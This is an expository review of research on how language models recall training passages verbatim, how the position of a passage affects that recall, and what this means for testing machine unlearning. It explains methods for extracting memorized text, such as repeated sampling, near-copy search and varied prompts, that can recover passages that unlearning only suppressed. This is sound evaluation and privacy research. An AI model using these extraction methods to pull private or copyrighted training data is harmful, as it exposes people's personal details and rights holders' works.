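# Position effects in language model verbatim recall and what they mean for unlearning evaluation

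## How verbatim recall and unlearning are measured

Verbatim recall occurs when a language model outputs a passage from its training data word for word, or nearly so. Most of what large language models learn is general, but they also retain some passages closely enough to repeat them. This raises copyright questions when the passage comes from a novel and privacy questions when it contains someone's personal details. One proposed remedy is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data.

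Testers commonly check whether unlearning worked by giving the model the start of a passage and seeing whether it supplies the rest. If it doesn't, that suggests the unlearning worked, but the strength of this evidence depends on the test. A model may reproduce a passage from one starting point but not from another, and the result also varies with where and how often the passage appeared in training.

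### Tokens and decoding

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's first Llama models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the output is long enough. The context window is the stretch of tokens that the model processes at once, during training or use.

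Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the output varies. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, describes three common ways of adjusting the draw. Temperature makes the probabilities more or less even. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability passes a set level. Deployed systems often sample, while most tests of verbatim recall decode greedily.

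### The prefix-suffix test

A tester might take the sentence from *The Great Gatsby* that begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy" and split it after the word "retreated". The text before the split is the prefix, which the tester gives the model as a prompt. The suffix is the remaining 27 words of the sentence, starting with "back into their money or their vast carelessness". If the model produces those words, the suffix is extractable under that test.

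Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) use this sentence as their example in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. For their main measurements, they use the more usual format of a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. This format suits models that continue a text. Chatbots reply to a prompt instead of continuing it, so a chatbot's failure to finish the sentence is harder to interpret.

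With greedy decoding, the test gives a yes or a no, and either result can be misleading. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg et al., 2024) describes a false negative from Pythia 12B, an open research model. The model ranked the true token first for each of the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but second for the 37th. Greedy decoding therefore chose a wrong token, and the output diverged from the original after that. The model would have got all the remaining tokens right if the second-ranked token had been chosen. Under top-k sampling, the same model produced the entire suffix 16.2% of the time.

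A test for recall can also give a false positive. In a post on its memorization research, the Stanford AI Lab describes prompting another Pythia model with part of a list of medical abbreviations. The model continued with text that occurs exactly once in its training data. An earlier version of the model, saved before training reached that passage, wrote the same continuation, so the match did not show recall after a single exposure. The text was predictable from the usual pattern of such lists. Even a perfect match therefore needs to be compared with the output of a model that has never seen the passage.

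### Scoring the output

If a model returns the whole Gatsby suffix but writes "held them together" where Fitzgerald wrote "kept them together", the common measures of verbatim recall produce quite different results.

Exact match counts a suffix as recalled only if the model reproduces all of it unchanged. A near-perfect copy fails if a single word or punctuation mark differs, and longer suffixes offer more chances for that to happen.

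The longest common contiguous substring is the longest unbroken run of words that the output shares with the true text. The changed word is in the middle of the suffix, so the run is 13 words out of 27. This score is good for finding copied blocks, but it doesn't count correct words outside the longest block.

ROUGE-L scores the longest sequence of words that the two texts share, allowing gaps, on a scale from 0 to 1. The altered sentence scores 26 out of 27, or 0.96, when measured against the length of the true suffix. Because gaps are allowed, unrelated texts also score above 0, since any two pieces of English contain words such as "the", "and" and "of" in roughly compatible orders. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025), which uses books from Project Gutenberg, puts the score for unrelated suffixes at about 0.18. A model can therefore score 0.2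 without having recalled any of the text. A low average can also hide perfect recall of a few passages. If a model recites 2 passages in 100 perfectly and scores 0.18 on the rest, its average is still below 0.20. Some researchers instead set a threshold for each passage. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) counts a score of 0.5 or more as high-overlap recovery.

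To measure perplexity without having the model generate text, the tester feeds it the true suffix and records the probability it assigns to each token given the ones before. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities (the geometric mean of m numbers is the m-th root of their product). A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, while 4 means, roughly, that the model was as unsure at each step as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

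Perplexity can detect learning that the overlap scores miss. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues placed repeated book passages thousands of tokens into each training sequence. As the number of exposures rose from 1 to 128, their largest model's perplexity on the true suffixes fell from about 82 to 3.6, while its ROUGE-L score rose only from 0.176 to 0.181. The model had clearly learned something about the passages but was still far from reciting them. A perplexity of 3.6 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 28%, and the chance of getting fifty such tokens in a row is around 1 in 10^28. Low perplexity alone is weak evidence of recall because it can also come from a predictable genre, as with the medical abbreviations.

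### Probabilistic extraction

Hayes and colleagues proposed replacing the yes or no with a probability. Call the model's probability for the first true suffix token q1, for the second (given that the first came out right) q2, and so on. The probability of producing the whole true suffix in one sample is the product

p = q1 × q2 × … × qm

where m is the number of tokens in the suffix. Nobody has to draw thousands of samples to find it. One pass of the model over the prefix and the true suffix yields every factor.

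Such a product shrinks quickly as the suffix gets longer. If every token has a probability of 90%, the model produces a 50-token suffix about 0.5% of the time and a 100-token suffix about 0.003% of the time. Cooper and colleagues found that the 30-billion-parameter Llama 1 model produces the 32-token Gatsby suffix with a probability of 35.2%, so it would take fewer than three attempts on average.

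Cooper and colleagues count a suffix as extractable if p is at least 0.1%, or one sample in a thousand. Over 50 tokens, this requires a geometric mean probability of 0.001^(1/50), or 87.1%, per token. To check that suffixes would not reach this threshold by chance, they tested Llama models on books published after the models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, which appear in many other places, no text came close to the threshold. In one novel, none of the roughly 62,000 test sequences had a probability as high as 10^-13 percent. The threshold probably excludes a good deal of real memorization, but Cooper and colleagues say they would rather undercount memorization than overcount it.

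The same 0.1% threshold requires a different per-token probability when the suffix length changes. Von Arx and Dieudonné apply it to 32-token suffixes, where it requires only 80.6% per token. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) also uses 32 tokens but sets the threshold at a natural-log probability of −16. That is about 61% per token, or one success in roughly nine million samples. "Extractable" means very different things in that paper and in the study of books, so their rates are not comparable.

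Here p is the chance that a single sample succeeds, so the chance of at least one success grows with the number of samples. All n independent samples fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Probability per sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the usual bar) | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
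| 16.2% (the Pythia example) | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 35.2% (the Gatsby example) | 98.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Repeating a greedy test adds nothing because the output never changes, but repeated sampling can extract much more. Hayes and colleagues tested the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on 10,000 examples from the Enron email collection and found that greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them, while sampling could extract up to 9.04%. With only a few attempts, greedy decoding can extract more than sampling because it is better at recovering strongly memorized passages on the first try. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that random decoding needed between 3 and 81 samples per passage to overtake greedy decoding.

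Probabilistic extraction can also miss memorized text. A few improbable tokens can bring the product of the token probabilities below the threshold. For example, 49 tokens at 99% and one at 0.1% give about 0.06%. Under top-k sampling, a true token outside the top k makes p exactly zero, even if the model assigns high probability to all the others. Probabilistic extraction also doesn't count near-copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding up the probabilities of outputs within a few edits of the true suffix. In the paper's Gatsby example, the exact suffix had a probability of 14.3%, and including two near-copies brought the total to 35.8%. Some passages went from zero to over 85% when near-copies were counted. The method gives a lower bound because there are too many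 possible near-copies to check them all.

### Four meanings of "position"

A passage's "position" can mean its place in the source document, in a training sequence, in the order of training, or in a test prompt, and results about one do not automatically carry over to the others. For example, a page from chapter 20 of a novel is late in the book, but developers split training text into fixed-length sequences, and the page may happen to start one. That sequence may come up on the first day of training or the last. A tester may later put the page at the top of a prompt or below several retrieved documents.

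Offset is a prefix's position in the training context window, measured as the number of tokens between the start of the training sequence and the start of the prefix taken from it. The main evidence here comes from studies that train models from scratch on planted books, because the experimenters know where every sequence began. These studies found that verbatim recall falls when the prefix comes from further inside the training sequence, which is called the offset effect.

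Tests of released models on books mostly examine how recall varies with position in the book or document. Cooper and colleagues run a 100-token test every ten characters through an entire book and map where recall is strong. They use so many overlapping starting points partly because outsiders typically don't know how the developer divided the text. Weak recall in one part of the book might be due to where the text was divided, how rarely that chapter is quoted, or something else.

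A passage's place in the order of training is how early or late it appeared in the training run. Studies of repetition and timing in training examine this, usually by comparing saved versions of one model. It is easy to confuse with exposure frequency, the number of times the passage appeared in training, because a passage that appears often is also more likely to have appeared recently.

Place in the test prompt is the only one of the four that a tester can change freely after training. Prompt experiments vary it directly, for instance by putting other text before the prefix. Unlearning tests involve both place in the prompt and place in the document. The MUSE benchmark, for example, prompts with the first tokens of each sequence it checks, and harder tests of unlearned models move the starting point. Studies of model internals bear on place in the window and place in the prompt because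 they trace which earlier tokens a prediction depends on. The legal material most clearly involves place in the document. For its exhibit against OpenAI, the New York Times prompted GPT-4 with the opening sentences of articles, according to the Stanford AI Lab.

A tester can unintentionally change both the context before a prefix and the prefix's position. Suppose a tester takes a prefix from 2,048 tokens into a training sequence and uses it alone as the prompt. This removes the 2,048 tokens that came before it in training and moves the prefix to the start of the context window. A drop in recall could come from the missing context, the new position, or both.

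### Unlearning and the retrained reference model

Interest in unlearning grew out of the right to erasure in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A company can delete a person's record from a database, but a trained model doesn't store that record as a separate entry that can be deleted. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that "unlearning" now covers two goals: removing the effect of particular training data from the model, and suppressing particular content in its outputs. A method can do well on one and poorly on the other.

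*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary. The forget set is the data that an unlearning method is meant to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. The retrained reference model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Ideally, the unlearned model and the reference model would behave alike on any text and by any measure. Unlearning can therefore go too far. If the unlearned model assigns the forget set a much lower probability than the reference model does, the abnormal score hints that the text was once in the training data.

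Retraining a large model for every deletion request is too expensive, so researchers retrain mainly in small experiments. Otherwise, they use substitutes, such as the earlier saved version of the model in the medical example or the newly published books in the study of Llama.

The reference model does not score zero either. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could strip every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data and still end up with a model able to draw something that resembles him. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), which samples many answers to each question and scores the most revealing one, contains a smaller example. One question asked which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The answer, 669, was in a news article from the forget set. A retrained model that had never seen the article gave nonsense under greedy decoding,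 but 669 appeared among its 64 sampled answers. This was presumably a lucky guess, since a number close to 666 is a natural one to try. An unlearned model that gives the same answer once in 64 tries has therefore not been shown to remember anything. Giving the answer clearly more often than the reference model does would be evidence that it remembers.

### Absent, unreached and suppressed text

When a model fails to produce a passage, at least three different things could be true of it.

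The text may be absent, meaning the model carries no more trace of it than the retrained reference model would. To claim that the text has been removed is to claim that it is absent in this sense.

The model may have stored the passage but be able to produce it only from a different prompt than the one the tester used. Satvaty and colleagues observed this directly when they scored the same suffixes with and without a retrieved document in front of the prefix. Adding the document pushed suffixes below their threshold more often than above it, but some suffixes passed only with the document, so a test with the bare prefix would have missed them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for factual knowledge, separating facts that a model never encoded from facts that it encoded but does not recall when asked. Letting models reason before they answered recovered 40–65%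 of the encoded facts that they could not give directly. The parallel is loose because a model can state a fact in many ways but must reproduce a verbatim passage word for word.

The text may instead be suppressed, meaning that the model would produce it if nothing intervened. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, notes that suppression can act on the prompt, on the model's internal activity or on the final token scores. An output filter is the simplest case to diagnose because it doesn't change the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter and compute p as before, but someone who can only send prompts to a company's server cannot.

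Suppression through further training is harder to detect. It changes the weights, and it may lower the probability of the true suffix after the prompts used in that training while leaving the passage recoverable from others. On the trained prompts, exact match, ROUGE-L and even p could then be the same as if the text were gone. Testing again from the same starting points would repeat the result. Prompts that start elsewhere in the passage, or that put different text before it, might distinguish suppression from removal.

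## Models trained from scratch: the effect of where a passage sat

Testing unlearning by changing where a prompt starts requires knowing how much the starting point matters in an ordinary model. The studies of planted books measure this most directly, because the experimenters also chose how many copies of each passage to include in the training data.

### The planted books

Xu and colleagues used the architecture of Meta's Llama models to train models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (1B, 3B and 8B) on 83 billion tokens each. About 98% of the tokens came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the other 2% from Project Gutenberg. The Gutenberg books, which are in the public domain in the United States, stood in for copyrighted ones.

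Each sequence taken from the books was 8,192 tokens long, or roughly 6,000 English words, and filled the context window during training. The experimenters sorted the sequences into buckets of 500. All the sequences in a bucket appeared in training the same number of times, from 1 to 128 depending on the bucket. Every copy of a sequence started at the same token, so a given sentence was always at the same place in the window.

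The researchers tested the model with prefixes of 50 to 5,000 tokens, starting at offsets of 0 to 2,048 tokens. The model continued each prefix by greedy decoding, and they compared its output with the true suffix, typically for 500 tokens. This is ten times the usual suffix length, so a high score means that the model recited a page or more.

### Recall from the opening of a sequence

With a 500-token prefix at offset 0, recall depended heavily on exposure frequency and model size. The table also gives the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The true suffixes have a ratio of about 0.54.

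| Exposures | ROUGE-L, 1B | ROUGE-L, 8B | Type-token ratio, 1B | Type-token ratio, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.185 | 0.225 | 0.245 |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.231 | 0.384 |
| 16 | 0.183 | 0.372 | 0.323 | 0.472 |
| 32 | 0.250 | 0.710 | 0.443 | 0.512 |
| 64 | 0.522 | 0.888 | 0.497 | 0.530 |
| 128 | 0.744 | 0.965 | 0.521 | 0.538 |

Unrelated texts score about 0.18, so after 16 exposures the 1B model's output still matched the true suffix no better than chance. The 8B model was already well above that level. After 128 exposures, the 8B model's longest unbroken match covered 95% of the suffix on average, compared with 68% for the 1B model.

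Recall started late, then rose quickly with more exposures. Between 1 and 8 exposures, the 8B model's perplexity on the true suffixes fell from 16.1 to 3.4, but its ROUGE-L score barely changed. The score then rose from 0.19 at 8 exposures to 0.71 at 32.

Xu and colleagues estimate that substantial recall begins at about 64 exposures for the 1B model, 32 for the 3B and 16 for the 8B. They suggest that a 70B model might need only two or three. Extending their trend in a straight line gives a figure closer to four, but three model sizes are weak evidence for either estimate.

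When prompted with the first 50 tokens of a sequence, a model could reproduce up to 8,000 of the following tokens exactly. This is nearly the whole remainder of the sequence and far more than the 500 tokens in the standard test. So these models could store text from the far end of the context window, at least when they always saw it after the same opening.

### Recall from further inside

Recall dropped sharply even when the prefix started only 64 or 128 tokens into the sequence. In one published example, the 1B model had been trained on a sequence 128 times. Given the first 500 tokens, it reproduced the next 500 almost perfectly. When the 500-token prefix started at offset 128, the model got only the first few tokens of the suffix right. At offset 2,048, its output matched the true text only in scattered fragments.

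The model reproduced some text at offset 0 that it missed at offset 128. At offset 0, the prefix covers tokens 1 to 500 and the suffix covers tokens 501 to 1,000. At offset 128, the prefix covers tokens 129 to 628 and the suffix covers tokens 629 to 1,128. Both suffixes include tokens 629 to 1,000, which the model reproduced nearly perfectly after the first prefix but failed to produce after the second. A tester who had tried only the prefix at offset 128 might have concluded that the model had not memorized this text.

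In these models, testing only from the opening measures recall where it is strongest, so it can overstate recall elsewhere. According to Xu and colleagues, earlier studies took their prefixes from the beginning of documents or training sequences and implicitly assumed that recall was the same at other positions.

When recall failed, the output was often poor text. In the example at offset 2,048, the model kept repeating sentences built on the pattern "The … were the first to". The table also shows low type-token ratios for sequences with few exposures. After a single exposure, the 8B model's continuations had a ratio of 0.245, less than half that of real book text, and the ratio rose towards the normal level as recall improved.

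Greedy decoding often makes small models repeat themselves, so some looping is unsurprising. The loops at offset 2,048 do not show that the passage is missing from the model, since the model recited the same sequence from offset 0.

### Longer prefixes

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023) tested three families of models by feeding them prefixes from their training data and checking whether they completed the examples verbatim. Longer prefixes produced more recall, as one would expect, since a longer prefix gives the model more information about which passage it is in.

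In the planted-book experiments, longer prefixes recovered part of the lost recall, but only when they were taken from inside the sequence. At offset 0, the 1B and 3B models recalled most from prefixes of about 50 tokens and did worse as the prefix grew towards 5,000 tokens. The 8B model did about equally well with short and long prefixes.

To explain this, Xu and colleagues propose that the models use the earliest tokens in the context window as an anchor for retrieving memorized text. If so, 50 tokens from the opening already contain the anchor, and the next few thousand add little and may distract a small model. A prefix from later in the window lacks the anchor, so extra text helps the model identify the passage by other means.

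The suffix starts at the offset plus the length of the prefix, so a longer prefix also moves the tested text further in. At offset 0, a 50-token prefix tests recall of text near the opening, while a 5,000-token prefix tests recall of text 5,000 tokens in. The smaller models may therefore have scored lower with long prefixes because they stored the later text less well, rather than because the long prefix interfered with recall.

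Holding the suffix fixed still confounds prefix length with offset, because a longer prefix must then start closer to the beginning of the training sequence. Longer prefixes could therefore appear to help partly because their offsets are smaller. The 2023 finding may well be right for the prompts tested, but separating prefix length from offset requires knowing where each training sequence began.

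### What else changes with the offset

In these tests, the prefix is the whole prompt, so a prefix from a larger offset sits further from its training position and loses more of its original context. The offset effect therefore combines these two changes with any effect of the training position itself.

The design of the models gives a hint about which change matters most. Llama models encode position with rotary embeddings, which make the attention between two tokens depend on the distance between them, not on their absolute positions. Moving a whole prefix leaves the distances within it unchanged, so in principle the move should do little harm by itself. But a token from the middle of a paragraph becomes the first token of the window, which may matter because models tend to treat the first token in a special way (a phenomenon known as attention sinks). The other obvious possible cause is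 the loss of the earlier text.

Every training sequence began with a special token that marks the beginning of a document, and the models might have used this marker as an anchor for their memory of the passage. Xu and colleagues tested this by training another 1B model in which later tokens could not attend to the marker. Recall still fell as the offset rose from 0 to 50 and then to 100, so the offset effect does not require the marker, although the first ordinary word of the sequence could have served as the anchor instead. The change did no visible damage to the model, whose perplexity on Wikipedia text was 17.9, compared with 18.7 for the standard version.

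Separating the remaining explanations would take different prompts. If a prefix from offset 2,048 fails to trigger recall when used alone, a tester could put 2,048 tokens of unrelated text in front of it, which would return the prefix to its training position without restoring its context. If recall came back, the shift in position must have caused the failure. If it didn't, the tester could use the true preceding text instead, which would restore both position and context. A third prompt could have the sequence's true first 50 tokens, then filler, then the prefix. If the model recalled the passage from that prompt but not when only filler preceded the prefix, that would be direct evidence that the opening works as an anchor.

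The existing results already cover prompts with the true preceding text, because a 5,000-token prefix at offset 0 contains the opening and everything between it and the suffix, in the original positions. The 8B model's recall stayed high with these prefixes, even though the suffix started 5,000 tokens in. So that model, at least, had stored text from deep in the window and could reproduce it when the prompt included the text before it.

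To isolate the effect of a passage's position in training, an experimenter would have to train models on copies of the passage that start at different points in the window, keep the number of copies fixed, and test every model with the same prompt. Varying the prompts can't isolate this effect. Varying the starting points would also be closer to ordinary training data. Copies of a popular text on the web follow different material, so a developer's pipeline will usually cut them at different places. The planted sequences always started at the same token, which may have strengthened the role of the opening.

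### Displacing the passages

If models rely on the opening, removing a stable opening should make passages harder to recite. Xu and colleagues tested this by replacing roughly the first 4,000 tokens of each planted sequence with randomly chosen Gutenberg excerpts. The rest of the sequence appeared in training between 1 and 256 times, each time after different, unrelated text. No special token separated the random text from the repeated passage. They trained a 1B and an 8B model this way and prompted both with prefixes from the repeated part.

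The results for the 8B model are below, with its perplexity in the ordinary experiment for comparison. All figures are for 500-token suffixes after 500-token prefixes. The displaced prefixes come from the start of the repeated part.

| Exposures | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, displaced | ROUGE-L, displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1 | 82.2 | 0.176 |
| 8 | 3.43 | 12.8 | 0.179 |
| 16 | 1.23 | 5.01 | 0.182 |
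| 32 | 1.05 | 3.97 | 0.181 |
| 128 | 1.01 | 3.64 | 0.181 |
| 256 | – | 3.53 | 0.183 |

The displaced model's output showed no recall of the passage. Its ROUGE-L score stayed at the level of unrelated text even after 256 exposures, whereas 128 exposures in the ordinary setting had produced almost perfect recitation. The smaller model gave the same result, scoring 0.181 after 256 exposures.

The drop in the displaced 8B model's perplexity from 82.2 to 3.5 shows that it learned, but probably exaggerates how much. The starting value is strangely high, for no obvious reason. It is twice that of the displaced 1B model, although larger models normally predict text better, and about five times the ordinary 8B model's perplexity of 16.1 on passages seen only once. That 16.1 is a fairer baseline, and 256 exposures still brought a large improvement over it.

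It is harder to say whether displacement weakens storage of the passage, access to it, or both. Perplexity remained far above the ordinary level, which is evidence for weaker storage. A perplexity of 1.01 means a typical token probability of about 99%, compared with 28% for the displaced passage. Further repetition also helped little, lowering perplexity only from 3.97 at 32 exposures to 3.53 at 256.

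The ordinary experiment supports this reading. After 8 exposures, the ordinary 8B model had a perplexity of 3.43 and a ROUGE-L score of 0.191, close to the displaced model's figures after 256 exposures. Neither model could recite the passage at that level of perplexity. The displaced model therefore looks more like one stuck at an early stage of memorizing the passage than one that held a near-perfect copy but could not output it.

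But perplexity is also measured from a particular prompt. During training, the repeated part always came after about 4,000 tokens of other text, and in the test it came first. The model might predict the passage better with 4,000 tokens of random text in front, just as a prefix from offset 2,048 might do better in its old position. Until someone tests this, the perplexity of 3.5 applies to only one kind of prompt, and the model could have stored more of the passage than that figure suggests. On present evidence, displacement most likely weakens storage and may also weaken access.

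The experiment also changed two things at once, both of which Xu and colleagues mention when they explain the result. The repeated text moved deeper into the window, and it no longer followed the same opening each time. Depth can't be the full explanation, because in the ordinary setting a model could recite up to 8,000 tokens from the opening, so it must have stored text well beyond token 4,000. The changing opening is the more likely cause. An experimenter could test this by putting the same 4,000 tokens of another book before every copy of a passage, which would keep the depth and remove the variation. If the model then learned to recite the passage, that would show the variation had prevented it.

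The paper says that displacement removes the offset effect entirely, but its results don't fully support this. ROUGE-L stayed at about 0.18 for prefixes from anywhere in the repeated part, although it had no room to fall because that is already the level of unrelated text. The 8B model's perplexity rose from 3.53 at the start of the repeated part to 4.60 at 2,048 tokens in, which is a small offset effect that does not appear in the model's output. Longer prefixes made little difference, with ROUGE-L between 0.17 and 0.19 for prefixes of 50 to 3,000 tokens.

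Displacement removed most of the degenerate text. The 8B model's type-token ratio was 0.47 even for passages it had seen once. In one example from the 1B model, both the true suffix and the model's version describe an arrival among the Inuit at Nachvak, in Labrador, but the model's version gives the date as November 8th instead of July 16th and mentions whale sightings instead of drift ice. The shared subject isn't strong evidence of memorization, since the model had just read 500 tokens of the same book.

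The authors present displacement as a possible safeguard. A developer could place sensitive text deep in the training sequences and leave the rest of training unchanged. The displaced models did about as well as the ordinary ones on multiple-choice benchmarks, but their perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 19% higher at both model sizes.

Displacement also comes with no formal guarantee. It only makes a particular test fail, whereas differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect a model. All the tests in the study used greedy decoding, and the authors leave a systematic comparison of decoding methods to later work. The average perplexity suggests that sampling would not reproduce a whole suffix, but an average over many 500-token suffixes can hide short stretches that the model predicts very well. Someone who could choose prompts freely, or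 look for such stretches, might recover more.

The models were also small by current standards, and the exposure needed for recall fell quickly as model size increased. Batch size (the amount of text the model processes between weight updates) affected the results too. Quadrupling it without changing the total amount of text raised the 1B model's ROUGE-L score by up to 0.15 on heavily repeated sequences. The drop with offset is large enough that such details are unlikely to explain it, but the exact numbers are specific to these models and settings.

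### Training on passages with a gap

A later study by von Arx and Dieudonné gives some idea of whether the advantage of the opening survives a different kind of training. They compared ordinary left-to-right training with fill-in-the-middle training, which developers use to teach models to complete a gap in a text, such as one in the middle of a computer program. Software cuts a document at two random points and moves the middle piece to the end, with special tokens marking the pieces. The model then sees the text on both sides of the gap before it predicts what belongs there.

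The experiment used two 3-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 103 billion tokens, of which roughly 5% were repeated Gutenberg excerpts. Each excerpt was 4,096 tokens long and appeared between 1 and 128 times, with 2,810 excerpts at each of 12 frequency levels. One model saw the excerpts in their normal order, while the other saw them only in the fill-in-the-middle format, with new cutting points for each copy.

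The main test gave the models 100 tokens from each of ten randomly chosen places in each excerpt and asked for the next 32. Of the roughly 337,000 passages tested, the left-to-right model could produce only 3,279, or about 1%, at the usual threshold of 0.1% probability. The fill-in-the-middle model could produce 2,230. When the prefix instead came from the start of the excerpt, the average ROUGE-L score was much higher for both kinds of training. The same gap appeared in a pair of smaller, 1-billion-parameter models. The paper prints three recalled passages as examples, and all three directly follow the first 100 tokens of their excerpts.

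The experimenters discarded the first 10,000 characters of each book, so the result doesn't depend on famous opening lines. They also removed excerpts that a model trained only on web text already predicted suspiciously well.

The excerpts didn't all start at the beginning of a training sequence either. The software packed documents together into sequences of 16,384 tokens, in a format that normally prevents attention between documents. If the format did so here, the opening that matters is the first text the model can attend to, wherever it falls in the packed sequence.

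The advantage may have survived random cutting because, in the fill-in-the-middle format that von Arx and Dieudonné used, the piece before the gap still comes first. Each copy of an excerpt therefore begins with the same words after the marker, however the rest is rearranged. Xu and colleagues had speculated that fill-in-the-middle training would resemble displacement because it recombines the context around a passage, but displacement removed this fixed opening.

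The study also tested what the text on each side of the gap contributes. The model received 100 tokens of context, and the experimenters varied how many came from before the gap and how many from after it. Perplexity on the missing text was 60.2 when all the context came after the gap, and it fell to 27.9 as the context shifted to text entirely before the gap. In another test, on excerpts seen 128 times, they replaced the text on one side with unrelated text from a different excerpt. Replacing the text before the gap did considerably more harm than replacing the text after it.

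Much of that test relies on a loose measure, the share of true tokens that appear among the model's 40 most probable choices. This share was already 77.6% across all the excerpts when the model was given only the text after the gap, so most of it reflects a general ability to predict English. The test still clearly indicates that the text after a passage is a weak cue for reciting it, even for a model trained to use such text.

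This replication is useful but limited. The researchers thank two of the earlier paper's three authors for guidance, so the two groups are not entirely separate. They compared recall at openings with recall at random places, but did not measure how it changes from one offset to the next. They also prompted with each prefix alone, so the effect of its training position can't be separated from the effects of moving it and dropping its context.

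### Facts from the middle of a document

Position also matters when the test asks for a fact instead of a passage. In *Where is the answer?*, Saito, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing chat models on new documents and on questions about some of them, then tested the models on held-back questions about the rest. Although they did not train models from scratch, they also controlled where each piece of information sat.

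Most of the documents were summaries of Wikipedia articles about films from 2023. In the simplest version of the test, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters gave exactly the right answer to 40.9% of questions about the first sentence of a summary. That fell to 6.3% for the second sentence and was 10.7% for the sixth sentence and later. The 70-billion-parameter version did better at every position but also dropped, from 65.3% for the first sentence to 27.2% for the second.

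First sentences may contain easier facts, such as who directed the film. To control for this, Saito and colleagues swapped the first sentence of every document with the second, the third and so on, and trained a separate model for each arrangement. Accuracy on questions about that sentence still fell when it came later. Accuracy was also lower for languages listed later in a set of artificial documents that gave five languages spoken by an invented person, where every fact has the same form.

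The models had learned the documents, as their perplexity on the full training text was almost exactly 1.00. Saito and colleagues measured perplexity on the moved sentence without the sentences that had preceded it in training. The later the sentence had appeared in the document, the higher its perplexity. Something similar happens with a book prefix taken from inside a training sequence. The model has learned the text as a continuation of what precedes it, and it predicts the text less well when that context is missing.

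Their explanation is that ordinary training rewards the model for using every preceding token, including those unrelated to the fact. To discourage this, they replaced some input tokens with random ones during training but kept the original text as the prediction target. With this change, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose to 60.1% for the first sentence and 26.9% for the second. In the sentence-swapping test, the 70-billion-parameter model lost less than two percentage points between the best and worst positions.

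Training for longer was a less reliable remedy. Doubling the number of training steps improved the 7-billion-parameter Llama model's answers about the first sentence, which it could already recall most easily, but did little for the rest of the document. Another model, Zephyr, improved across much more of the document.

These models could predict the documents almost word for word from the beginning, but they still got most questions about the later sentences wrong. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the sentence containing the correct answer.

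## Training studies of repetition and timing

A model may fail to produce a passage because the passage appeared too few times in its training data to be memorized. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) gave an early estimate of the effect of repetition. The share of passages that a model could complete grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, so going from 10 copies to 100 raised the share about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

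Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, found a similar relationship in Pythia 1B and in Amber 7B, another open model. They also measured how far a standard compression program could shrink each passage, and found that the models memorized repetitive, easily compressed passages after fewer copies.

This rule describes an average over very mixed text. In the more uniform books that Xu and colleagues planted, the 8B model's recall barely changed over the first 8 exposures and then rose steeply. Web text probably contains passages whose recall starts to rise at very different exposure counts, which would smooth the average curve.

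Counting copies in an existing corpus also has a drawback because people copy some kinds of text more than others. Software licences and website disclaimers are common and predictable, so a model may complete them easily for either reason. Researchers separate the two effects by inserting their own passages into the training data.

### Injecting new text into Pythia

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, started from checkpoints (saved versions) of Pythia models and continued training two copies of each. One copy received the original data. The other received the same data, except that new sequences replaced some of the original ones at regular intervals. Any difference between the two copies therefore came from the new sequences.

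The experimenters used 100 sequences of 256 tokens from web pages published after Pythia's training data cutoff. To score a sequence, they prompted the model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens in it, let it continue by greedy decoding, and recorded the longest correct continuation. This test covers nearly every starting point, so a low score can't be due to an unlucky choice of prefix.

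Pythia 6.9B memorized very little from a single exposure. With 128 sequences in each training batch, it could reproduce at most about 12 tokens in a row, and it reached that peak roughly 25 to 100 steps after seeing the text. Larger batches reduced this further, and Pythia's own training used 1,024 sequences per batch. The experiment also started with a fresh optimizer (the part of the training software that turns gradients into weight updates), which gives the first few batches unusual influence, so 12 tokens is more likely an overestimate than an underestimate.

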